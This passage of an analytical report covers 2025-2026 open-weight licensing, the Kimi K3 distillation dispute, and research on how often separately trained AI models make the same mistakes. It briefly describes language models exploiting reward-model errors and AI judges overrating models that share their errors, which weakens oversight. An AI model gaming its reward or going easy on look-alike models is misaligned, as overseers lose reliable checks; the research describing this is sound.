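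The paper's model assumes that the incumbent can be fully open and still charge a high fee. This is its least realistic assumption for open weights, because the deployer could download the weights and run them itself, or pay a cheaper host. The paper's main example is Alibaba, which publishes Qwen models and also sells access to them on its own cloud. The paper's model fits better if the licence stops other companies from selling access to the weights. Developers added such terms to several large models in 2026.

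### Openings and closings in 2025 and 2026

On July 12, 2025, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K2, OpenAI postponed its own open model indefinitely, saying it needed more safety tests. It released gpt-oss on August 5 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use, while keeping its flagship models closed. OpenAI had changed course before, when it eventually published GPT-2's weights in 2019 but kept GPT-3 closed in 2020.

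Meta reversed itself on releasing weights within a year. It introduced Muse Spark on April 8, 2026 without releasing the weights, and Fortune (2026) called the model even more proprietary than its paid rivals because only selected partners could use the API. On August 10, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta promised the same day to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and to win political support.

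Meta released the larger weights on October 15. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Meta is publishing strong models again, but it has not released the weights of Muse Wonder, a more advanced model it had recently launched. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology.

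Other American companies have also released open models. As of early September, RedMonk considered Nvidia's Nemotron and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines, rare exceptions to China's lead among the largest and best open models. In October another start-up, Reflection, announced its first model, Beam. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Beam and Muse Spark Open, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one, and estimates that the two releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Amazon mostly acts as a host, offering Muse Spark Open on its SageMaker service.

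Alibaba published a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 along with the larger, restricted version. But in mid-November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without weights, Bloomberg reported.

#### Stricter licences for the largest models

Moonshot has added licence conditions as its models have improved. The licence for Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, requires a company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name in its product. Kimi K3's licence has a similar rule and a much more important one about hosting. A company that sells access to language models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in annual revenue. The hosting rule exempts finished products with the model built into particular features, according to The Indian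 Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. A legal assistant like Harvey's would therefore probably not need an agreement, but almost every cloud company would, as Graham and Xu point out.

Meta set the same $20 million threshold for hosting Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek's licences have no such limit, and neither do those of many smaller models. In June, AI Central listed Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. Large models can also have permissive licences. Zhipu AI released GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, under the MIT licence, which is as permissive as Apache 2.0.

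Moonshot's change from K2 to K3 looks like a move from Harvest to Defend, because the company became less open once it had customers to lose. But K3 is also a far more capable and expensive model, which would be reason enough to charge hosts.

### Whether open weights are closing up

Alderson argued in 2026 that open weights were "quietly closing up". The evidence was that Meta had stopped releasing weights (it later resumed), Alibaba was offering more models first or only through its API, and Moonshot and Mistral had attached conditions to their weights. Alderson acknowledged that DeepSeek had become more permissive.

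Since then, Meta has resumed releasing weights and new American developers have joined it, contrary to the prediction that the best open models might stop coming out. But Alderson was right about the terms. Three of the strongest open models of 2026 (Kimi K3, the largest Qwen 3.8-Max and Muse Spark Open) come with commercial restrictions. Developers are also holding back their best models, which is consistent with Habibi's finding, cited by Jamison and Yu, that the incentive to release a model may decline as it approaches the frontier.

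Buyers will probably continue to get open models slightly behind the best, but with fewer companies free to host the largest ones. Releases are unlikely to stop completely because developers have different motives. A fall in chip margins would not affect Meta's advertising, and a change of mind at Meta would not affect DeepSeek. The greater danger is that most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which face the same government and similar pressure to make money. A policy change in Beijing could stop several of them at once, and an American ban, which officials floated in July, could cut off buyers in the United States. Companies could still run weights they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the best models with each new closed release.

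### Keeping track of releases

Anyone can follow these changes with a log of each major developer's strongest model, updated every few months:

| Model | First offered or promised | Weights published | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Offered July 16, 2026 | July 27, after 11 days | Large hosts need an agreement |
| Muse Spark Open | Promised August 10, 2026 | October 15, after 66 days | Large hosts need an agreement |
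| Mistral Large 4 | Announced by October 17, 2026 | Not by October 17 | To be checked on release |
| Muse Wonder | Launched by October 2026 | Withheld | Closed |
| Qwen4-Max | Launched mid-November 2026 | Not at launch | Closed at launch |

The share of models with published weights is the simplest measure, but it depends heavily on which models are on the list. In a post from around the end of May, RedMonk (2026) counted 28 closed models. In September it was tracking 96 models, of which 51% were open in some form and about 47 were closed. Because RedMonk had added models to its list in between, the increase does not show that developers were becoming less open. Using a fixed list of developers avoids this problem, and counting only the strongest model from each keeps many small releases from hiding the loss of a large one.

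Delays can give an earlier warning. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after a launch, while American ones have often taken a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. Meta went from same-day release with Llama 2 to 96 days with Llama 3.1, and never published the weights of a later model, Behemoth. An average over published models would leave Behemoth out, so a developer that had stopped releasing its largest models could still look prompt. Counting an unpublished model as delayed by at least the time since its launch avoids this problem. If the strongest models from two or three of the leading Chinese developers still had no published weights a hundred days after launch, that would be much better evidence of a shift to closed models than any single closed launch.

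An announcement is not enough evidence for a log entry. RedMonk listed Muse Glimmer as announced with its weights still to come, while Hugging Face described it as released on August 10 and had demos running. The model's download page can show whether the weights are available. Mozilla's recurring report also marks models whose promised weights have not yet been released. The licence file is worth rereading with each version, mainly to check who may host the model, at what revenue the limits begin, and whether others may train new models on its outputs.

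## Identifying what makes separately trained models alike

Even when new models keep appearing, the models beneath applications may lack variety, either because users all choose the same one or because developers build models that behave much alike. A user can avoid the first problem by picking a less popular model, but this helps much less with the second, because the alternative may make the same mistakes.

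### Why users choose the same model

Suppose two banks use AI to screen the same loan applicants. The best model misjudges 10% of them and the next best misjudges 12%. Each bank chooses the best model, so both misjudge the same 10% of applicants. If one bank had chosen the other model and the two models' errors were independent, both banks would misjudge the same applicant in only 1.2% of cases (0.10 × 0.12).

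For every hundred applicants, the two banks make 20 errors in total if they share a model and 22 if they don't. Using different models therefore adds two errors but prevents nearly nine cases in which both banks err on the same applicant. This reduces total harm if an error by both banks adds extra harm equal to at least 23% of the harm from a single error. An applicant with nowhere else to borrow could easily suffer that much extra harm, but neither bank bears it, so neither has a reason to use the weaker model.

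In this example, sharing at least reduces the total number of errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing can also lower the average quality of decisions, even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms take turns in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate left in a shared pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator's ranking or a more accurate algorithmic ranking, which is the same for both firms.

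An invented pool of one good candidate and two equally poor ones shows how both firms can lose. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the good candidate first 50% of the time and in the top two 80% of the time. The algorithm does slightly better, with 55% and 81%. The firms' chances of hiring the good candidate are then as follows:

| Choice | Firm using its own evaluator | Firm using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
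| Both use their own evaluators | 41.3% each | – |
| One uses the algorithm | 39.6% | 44.5% |
| Both use the algorithm | – | 40.5% each |

A firm improves its chances by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both switch, each does worse than if neither had. The firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates independently.

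Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm produces this trap. Their proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. A firm whose rival uses that algorithm prefers its own human evaluator, because an independent ranking is more useful than a shared one. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the algorithm and its evaluator. It would still be better off at that point if its rival used a human, because a less accurate rival is less likely to take the best candidate first. Both firms would therefore do better with human evaluators. If the algorithm improves slightly more, both firms strictly prefer it but are still worse off than if both used humans. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is still better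 on average than its second, and that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Once the algorithm is far more accurate than the humans, sharing it benefits everyone.

The loss is also limited. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg (not Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2021 paper), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that firms choosing selfishly still get at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement, for any number of firms and sources of advice. In the invented pool, the firms lose less than 2% compared with using their own evaluators.

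The guarantee assumes that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A model with a systematic bias against some group violates that assumption, and the possible loss grows without limit as the bias increases. The calculation also measures only the quality of the people hired, so it leaves out the harm to a candidate whom every firm rejects for the same bad reason.

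### When it pays to be different

Some users lose money by producing the same thing as everyone else, which gives them a reason to choose a different model. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models producers who use AI to make content and share the demand when their outputs coincide. In one example, two producers choose between a popular type of content worth 3 and a niche type worth 2. If both always make the popular type, together they serve demand worth 3. But each can gain by sometimes making the niche type, and in equilibrium each does so a fifth of the time, which raises the expected total to 3.6. If each made the niche type two fifths of the time, the expected total would be 3.8, the most they can achieve with a common strategy.

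So competition increases variety but leaves it below the ideal level. Raghavan proved that this holds generally in the model and that selfish choices again produce at least half the best possible value.

Raghavan tested these ideas with Scattergories, a word game in which players name, for example, a fish beginning with S, and score best with an answer nobody else gives. The players were six small open-weight models. Playing alone, Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 only 68%. But with more players, Phi-3.5 became the better choice for most, because its less obvious answers were more often correct. In every pair of models, both kept some users once there were enough players.

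Rewording the request diversified the results less than changing models did. Raghavan ran each model with 11 prompts and three randomness settings, then used an algorithm to sort the results into six groups by how they ranked possible answers. The groups matched the six models exactly, and the two Llama models were especially similar. Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models and found that different prompts create some diversity, although the similarity between models is real.

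Scattergories players lose points themselves when their answers match, but in the loan example the harm falls on the rejected applicant. Competition is therefore more likely to diversify the models behind advertising or product design than those behind loan screening. A company that uses one model to check another has more incentive than the banks to avoid joint failures, because those failures harm the company itself. But it still needs to know whether the models' errors coincide.

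### How often different models give the same answer

Coordination games give a rough idea of how much of the sameness comes from using one model and how much from different models being alike. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 open and closed models and 301 Americans to name things such as a city, a colour or a disease. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others had to match an unseen partner, or to avoid matching one. Each model answered each of the 12 questions 50 times under each instruction. Pairs gave the same answer at these rates:

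| Instruction | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Match the partner | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Differ from the partner | 27% | 9% | 4% |

Two copies of the same model agreed 44 percentage points more often than two people did when neither pair had a reason to match or differ. For two different models, the gap was 23 points. By this measure, about half the extra agreement comes from users sharing a model and half from developers building similar ones.

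Some of the 16 models are related, such as Phi-4 and its reasoning version, so the figure for different models slightly overstates how alike unrelated models are. The people all lived in one country, so they probably agreed more than a worldwide sample would.

The models' written reasoning in that condition reflected the goal of giving different answers and mostly discussed obscure ones, but the models often gave the same obscure answer. Models designed to reason step by step did better than the others, and asking a model to list many answers and pick one at random also helped. Ballestero and colleagues collected the data in November 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

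### Overlapping data and architectures

Developers of both open and closed models train on text from the public web. If that text contains a mistake or leaves something out, training several models on it will do little to correct the problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses mathematically when several models trained on one dataset will all fail on the same case.

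Their argument depends on whether an error comes from the data or from the random choices made during training. Suppose that one qualified job applicant in 10,000 has an unusual career, and that a dataset contains 10,000 randomly chosen applicants. There is a 37% chance that it includes nobody with that career, in which case every model trained on it may reject such applicants, however many times developers retrain. Tripling the number of applicants in the dataset cuts the chance of leaving them out to 5%. If the error comes from random choices instead, retraining with new ones can help, and the chance that every version makes the error may shrink exponentially with the number of versions.

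Giving each model its own data makes shared failures rarer for both kinds of error. If each of three models would misjudge a particular applicant 10% of the time, and they learn from independent samples, all three misjudge that applicant 0.1% of the time. But splitting a fixed dataset three ways leaves each model with less data to learn from.

These results are about simple classifiers. Few developers publish their training data, so nobody outside the companies can measure how much it overlaps among the leading models. Publishing datasets increases the overlap, as when SB Intuitions trained its Japanese models with data from Nvidia, but publishing weights alone does not. Closed developers have a commercial reason to seek exclusive data, and Raghavan argues that data is worth more in a competitive market if rivals lack it. But adding private data to the same web text may change only part of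 a model's behaviour.

Open weights make architectures more alike because rivals can get a working design from the configuration file. Kimi K2's design, for example, is close to DeepSeek V3's. A closed developer can keep its design secret, so others are more likely to arrive at a different one, though ideas also spread through papers and departing employees.

Designs also spread when developers build new models from existing ones. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) traced how the ability to handle images as well as text spread among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunings of text models, only 50 produced a model that handled images. Developers who wanted that ability mostly started from a model that already had it. Three parent models accounted for 48.9% of the recorded fine-tunings from one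 image-and-text model to another, although the concentration fell over time. About 60% of image-and-text models listed no parent, but some of their uploaders had probably left the field empty.

Sharing an architecture is weaker evidence of shared failures than sharing weights or data. Two networks with the same number of layers can learn different things from different text. A developer that copies a rival's architecture may also copy its training methods, so it is hard to tell whether the architecture or the training makes the models alike.

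### Shared benchmarks and suppliers of feedback

Developers compare their models on the same public tests and keep the changes that raise their scores. If a test rewards a particular way of solving problems, models from rival companies will tend to use it. Most tests also score only one answer per question, so they don't measure the quality or variety of a model's other answers. Llama 3.1 would have easily beaten Phi-3.5 on a test of first answers, although Phi-3.5 was more useful to players who needed to differ. Raghavan suggests that Llama's more extensive fine-tuning may have concentrated it on a single best answer, but did not check this against a version without the fine-tuning.

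Benchmarks affect both open and closed developers, but open developers may depend on them more because a good public score helps an unfamiliar model win downloads. Open models trail closed ones by more on private tests than on public ones, which is consistent with this explanation. However, this gap does not show that tuning to the same tests makes models fail on the same inputs.

After pretraining, developers use human judgements to shape a model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A developer first trains the model to follow instructions. It then collects people's preferences between answers and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, it adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert also describes a newer stage in which developers train the model on tasks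 with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

The reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, for example, training may make the model's answers needlessly long. Two developers that buy ratings from the same company, or hire raters who follow the same instructions, could give their models the same flaws. If they buy the same practice tasks, both models could be left untrained on whatever those tasks omit.

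Lambert mentions a large industry that sells this kind of training as a service, so it is plausible that developers share suppliers. How often leading developers do so, and how much that makes their models alike, is unknown. When closed developers keep their suppliers secret, similarity from this source is hard to detect. Open developers can add to the similarity by publishing ratings or reward models that others reuse. An assessor comparing two models could ask each developer who supplied its ratings and practice tasks, and whether another AI model produced any of them.

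### How distillation copies behaviour

Distillation turns an AI model into a supplier of training material. In the simplest form, for each question *x* and teacher's answer *y*, the developer adjusts the student to make

−log *p*(*y* | *x*)

as small as possible on average, where *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's answer. The average is smallest when the student gives each answer as often as the teacher does. If the teacher gives the same wrong date for a battle 70% of the time, training pushes the student towards giving that date 70% of the time too. The developer can discard wrong answers where it is able to check them, as with code that fails to run. Mistakes of judgement are much harder to filter out.

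Distillation needs only the teacher's answers, which a closed model's API provides, so an open model can grow to resemble a closed one without sharing any weights. If the teacher's weights are open, the developer can also train the new model to match the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which contains more information than a single answer. Open weights therefore make distillation easier, but closed models are more attractive teachers as long as they are more capable.

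Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes several other ways to learn from a model's outputs. A developer can have the teacher write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, then train the student on that reasoning. The developer can also have the teacher generate tens of thousands of practice tasks, or grade the student's answers. Grading teaches the student to give answers the teacher rates highly, without copying any of the teacher's sentences. Buying ratings from the same supplier has much the same effect on two developers' models.

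Distillation is also an ordinary way to make smaller models, and Anthropic acknowledges that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

#### Anthropic's account of February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had used resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

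According to Anthropic, Moonshot targeted coding, data analysis, computer use and image handling, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and to produce politically acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic noticed, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

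Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is specific, and few companies could collect it. But the post does not include the records, and Anthropic competes with the three companies. It also used the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it already supported.

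Distillation appears to have supplemented Moonshot's own training. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 3.4 million exchanges would come to 6.8 billion tokens, about 0.02% of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B. The length is a guess, but even exchanges ten times as long would provide far too little text to replace pretraining. The exchanges could still strongly affect how a model plans a task or phrases an answer, which developers mostly shape in the later stages of training.

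#### The White House accusation

The dispute grew over the following months. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about unauthorized copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. That month the US State Department also told its diplomats to draw attention to the copying.

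Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said US authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, and that the companies responsible could face sanctions, according to TAG24's *White House accuses Chinese AI startup of stealing Anthropic model*. A watermark here is a recognizable pattern in a model's outputs. Bessent did not say which patterns or models the authorities had examined.

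The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched access methods to avoid detection. He also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with advanced Nvidia chips and using such servers in Thailand, probably to train its models. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* quotes Anthropic's Sarah Heck, who said Chinese theft of American models creates serious national security risks.

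#### The replies

A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded". Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable had gone on public sale only about 15 days before K3's release, and joked that training a frontier model in that time would be a world record. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other AI experts objected that the government had offered no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

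Xian's point makes it very unlikely that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers from the beginning, but it does not rule out that Moonshot added them at the end of training. Fable was apparently also available before July, because The Standard reports that the US government withdrew it about a month before K3's launch. Moonshot could also have used outputs from earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

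On July 24 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, shared an open letter in which about 25 companies defended open-weight models and called distillation a legitimate, long-established research technique. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed. Many of the signers release open models or earn money when others run them, just as Anthropic earns money from keeping Claude closed.

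The legal argument has little bearing on diversity, because a student model trained with permission from its teacher's developer can pick up the same mistakes as one trained in secret.

#### What anyone has measured

The main published evidence on K3's likeness to Claude comes from responses about the model's identity. Soon after the launch, users shared a screenshot of a response that identified K3 as Claude, made by Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, then analysed many of K3's responses and found that a notable share identified the model as Claude, according to The Insider.

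That is reasonable evidence that K3's training data included Claude's outputs, but poor evidence of how they got there, because people post conversations with Claude online and any developer that collects web pages may pick them up. It is also not evidence about Fable in particular, or about whether K3 and Claude give the same wrong answers. Testing K3's published weights would not resolve this either, because weight tests do not detect distillation.

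A distilled model may not be a full copy of its teacher. According to the State Department's cable, such models appear to perform comparably to the original on selected benchmarks without matching its full performance. If so, they may fail on some inputs that the teacher handles well, and would not share those failures with the teacher.

Anthropic's account and Greenblatt's analysis make it likely that Moonshot used Claude's outputs at some stage, but how much Fable contributed to K3 is unproven. An independent tester could give K3, Fable and several other models new questions and compare their wrong answers, using Kimi K2 as a control because it predates Fable. If K3 shared many more wrong answers with Fable than K2 did, and its overlap with other leading models had not grown as much, distillation would be a better explanation than general progress.

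The result would also matter to customers who use products that other companies build on Moonshot's models. Harvey built Tenet on K3, so a law firm that used Tenet to check work done with Claude might be using a model that had learned from Claude. K3 would have picked up Claude's habits through the closed API and passed them to Tenet through its open weights, even though Tenet and Claude had no weights in common.

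### Whether capable models converge anyway

Models might also become alike simply by becoming more capable. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that capable networks converge on similar internal representations, the numbers they use to encode their inputs, because they are learning about the same world. A model that has to succeed at many tasks has fewer workable ways to represent its inputs, and a larger network is more likely to find one of them.

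Researchers can test this by giving two networks the same items and checking which items each network represents as similar. If six of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other, the overlap is 60%. Huh and colleagues found that overlap tended to rise with capability, even between language models given captions and vision models given the matching pictures, though it remained far from complete.

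In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that some similarity scores rise as networks get wider or deeper, even if the networks don't become more alike. Sionic AI's first comparison of Solar and GLM had a similar flaw. Gröger and colleagues corrected the inflated scores by shuffling the items to see what scores chance would produce. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items then disappeared, but there was still significant agreement between networks on which items were close neighbours.

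Even models that share the agreement that remains can fail on different inputs. For example, two models can both represent wolves as similar to dogs and still misidentify different photographs. But if the hypothesis is right, neither open weights nor closed APIs would prevent the convergence, and each additional general-purpose model would add less variety than the one before.

The coordination games suggest that separately trained models are alike partly for reasons other than learning about the same world. When asked to name any city, different models agreed far more often than people did, even though no answer was more accurate than another. Shared training text and similar fine-tuning explain this agreement better than learning about the same world does, and developers can change both the text and the fine-tuning.

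## Measuring how often different models make the same mistakes

Two models can share a design, training text and most frequent answers and still make mistakes on different inputs. Anyone who wants to use one model to catch another's errors therefore has to compare their errors directly. The comparison requires only the models' answers to the same questions, so it works for closed models behind APIs as well as for open-weight models.

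### Joint failures and matching wrong answers

Suppose an insurer tests two models on the same 1,000 questions about claims, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. Model A gets 100 wrong and model B gets 120. If the errors were independent, both models would fail on about 12 of the same questions, but they both fail on 61. They chose the same wrong answer on 37 of those 61, whereas random picks among the wrong answers would have matched on about 20.

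Neither model gives the insurer the right answer on any of the 61 questions. The 37 matching answers are more dangerous than the other 24, because B seems to confirm A's mistake. When the answers differ, somebody can at least notice the disagreement and look more closely.

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both models fail on a share of inputs equal to

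*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the joint failure rate is *p*₁*p*₂. With error rates of 10% and 12% and ρ = 0.5, the models fail together on 6.1% of inputs, compared with 1.2% if their errors were independent. The joint failure rate can't exceed the better model's error rate, so ρ can't be above 0.90 in this example.

With 61 joint failures in 1,000 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.6% to 7.6%. The insurer should also check the answer key, because a wrong key makes two correct answers count as a shared mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a test question whose key gives B although all four models answered D. The insurer also has to consider whether the 61 questions were simply hard, since hard questions make even unrelated models fail together.

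### Agreement among 350 models

Kim and colleagues measured how often over 350 models gave the same wrong answers. On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance. In a third comparison, 20 models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions. The researchers subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings and correlated the differences.

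They then used regression to estimate which characteristics went with higher agreement:

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models of average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

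On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than a shared developer to how often models made the same mistakes. Two unrelated models that were both well above average in accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 62% for two average models from one company. A buyer who switches to better models from separate companies may therefore get fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may coincide. On Hugging Face, where nearly all the models are open-weight, a shared company or architecture mattered more than accuracy.

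The 33% baseline is probably too low because question writers make some wrong options more tempting than others, and models may favour an option because of its position in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* uses a stricter baseline that shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions to preserve that model's tendencies, but applies it to only 46 questions. One comparison between GPT-4.1 and a Claude model was based on 12 joint errors and was not statistically significant.

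#### The CAPA measure

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that also uses the probability a model assigns to each option. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) ÷ (1 − *c*_exp)

Observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the average chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement, *c*_exp, is what independent models of the same accuracy would produce. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each question has *n* options,

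*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) ÷ (*n* − 1).

Two fully confident models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. A score of 0 would mean they agree no more often than independent models do.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

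They also had nine models grade 39 others' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% right against 41%. Kim and colleagues found the same problem on HELM. A judge overrates weaker models because it accepts the wrong answers it shares with them, and it underrates stronger models because it rejects their right answers to questions it would have got wrong.

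### When every employer rejects the same applicant

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Their 20 models ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each simulated firm interviewed its top quarter. If all 20 firms used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview, because every firm would interview the same quarter. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none, so variety among models prevented most of the exclusion but not all of it. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom careful recruiters would also have turned down.

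The effects changed when each firm could hire only one person and each person could take only one job. Among the arrangements with language models, firms made the best hires when they used the latest models from different companies, and the worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. But successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the same few people received many offers and could choose among them. Applying to 30 firms instead of one also helped less, making an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

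Real hiring records also show exclusion, though from a technology older than language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics, that scored how applicants played online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. If each application had independently carried the average 42% risk of rejection, the figure would have been about 0.02%. The fair baseline is higher because some positions rejected more applicants than others, but the researchers' own comparison also found more exclusion than chance would produce. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce.

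Gorecki and Hardt are less worried about language models. They found that people were rarely rejected by every model across six prediction tasks, even though the models were similar. They place current models between a monoculture and the opposite extreme, in which equally accurate models give very different results. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the simulation, because each firm there turned away three quarters of the applicants, which made rejection by every firm much more likely.

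Researchers began measuring exclusion before chatbots became common. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divided the observed rate at which all systems failed together by the rate expected if they failed independently. In the insurer's example, this ratio would be about 5. On three datasets, training systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it. Keeping the model fixed and training only a simple classifier on top made failures more alike than fine-tuning the whole model did. In 2023, Connor Toups and colleagues examined commercial services that classified text, images and speech. They found inputs that every service got wrong, and improvements to individual services rarely helped with those.

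### Open-ended answers and forecasts

Many requests have no single right answer, so researchers can measure only how alike the responses are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and compared the answers using an embedding model. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, while answers to unrelated requests scored 10% to 20%. DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several identical phrases when describing an imaginary range of phone cases.

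But unrelated requests are a poor baseline, because two descriptions of a phone case will share words no matter how original they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity of these pairs was 70% to 72%, near the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues had reported. Between 20% and 32% of them passed the 80% mark that the earlier study treated as convergence. That study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. But a third to a half of the apparent convergence at that mark could come from answering the same request.

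Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed a claim that metaphors about time fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. When they tested 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver (some answers offered several metaphors). This result challenges the claim of two groups but gives little reason to think the models are more varied.

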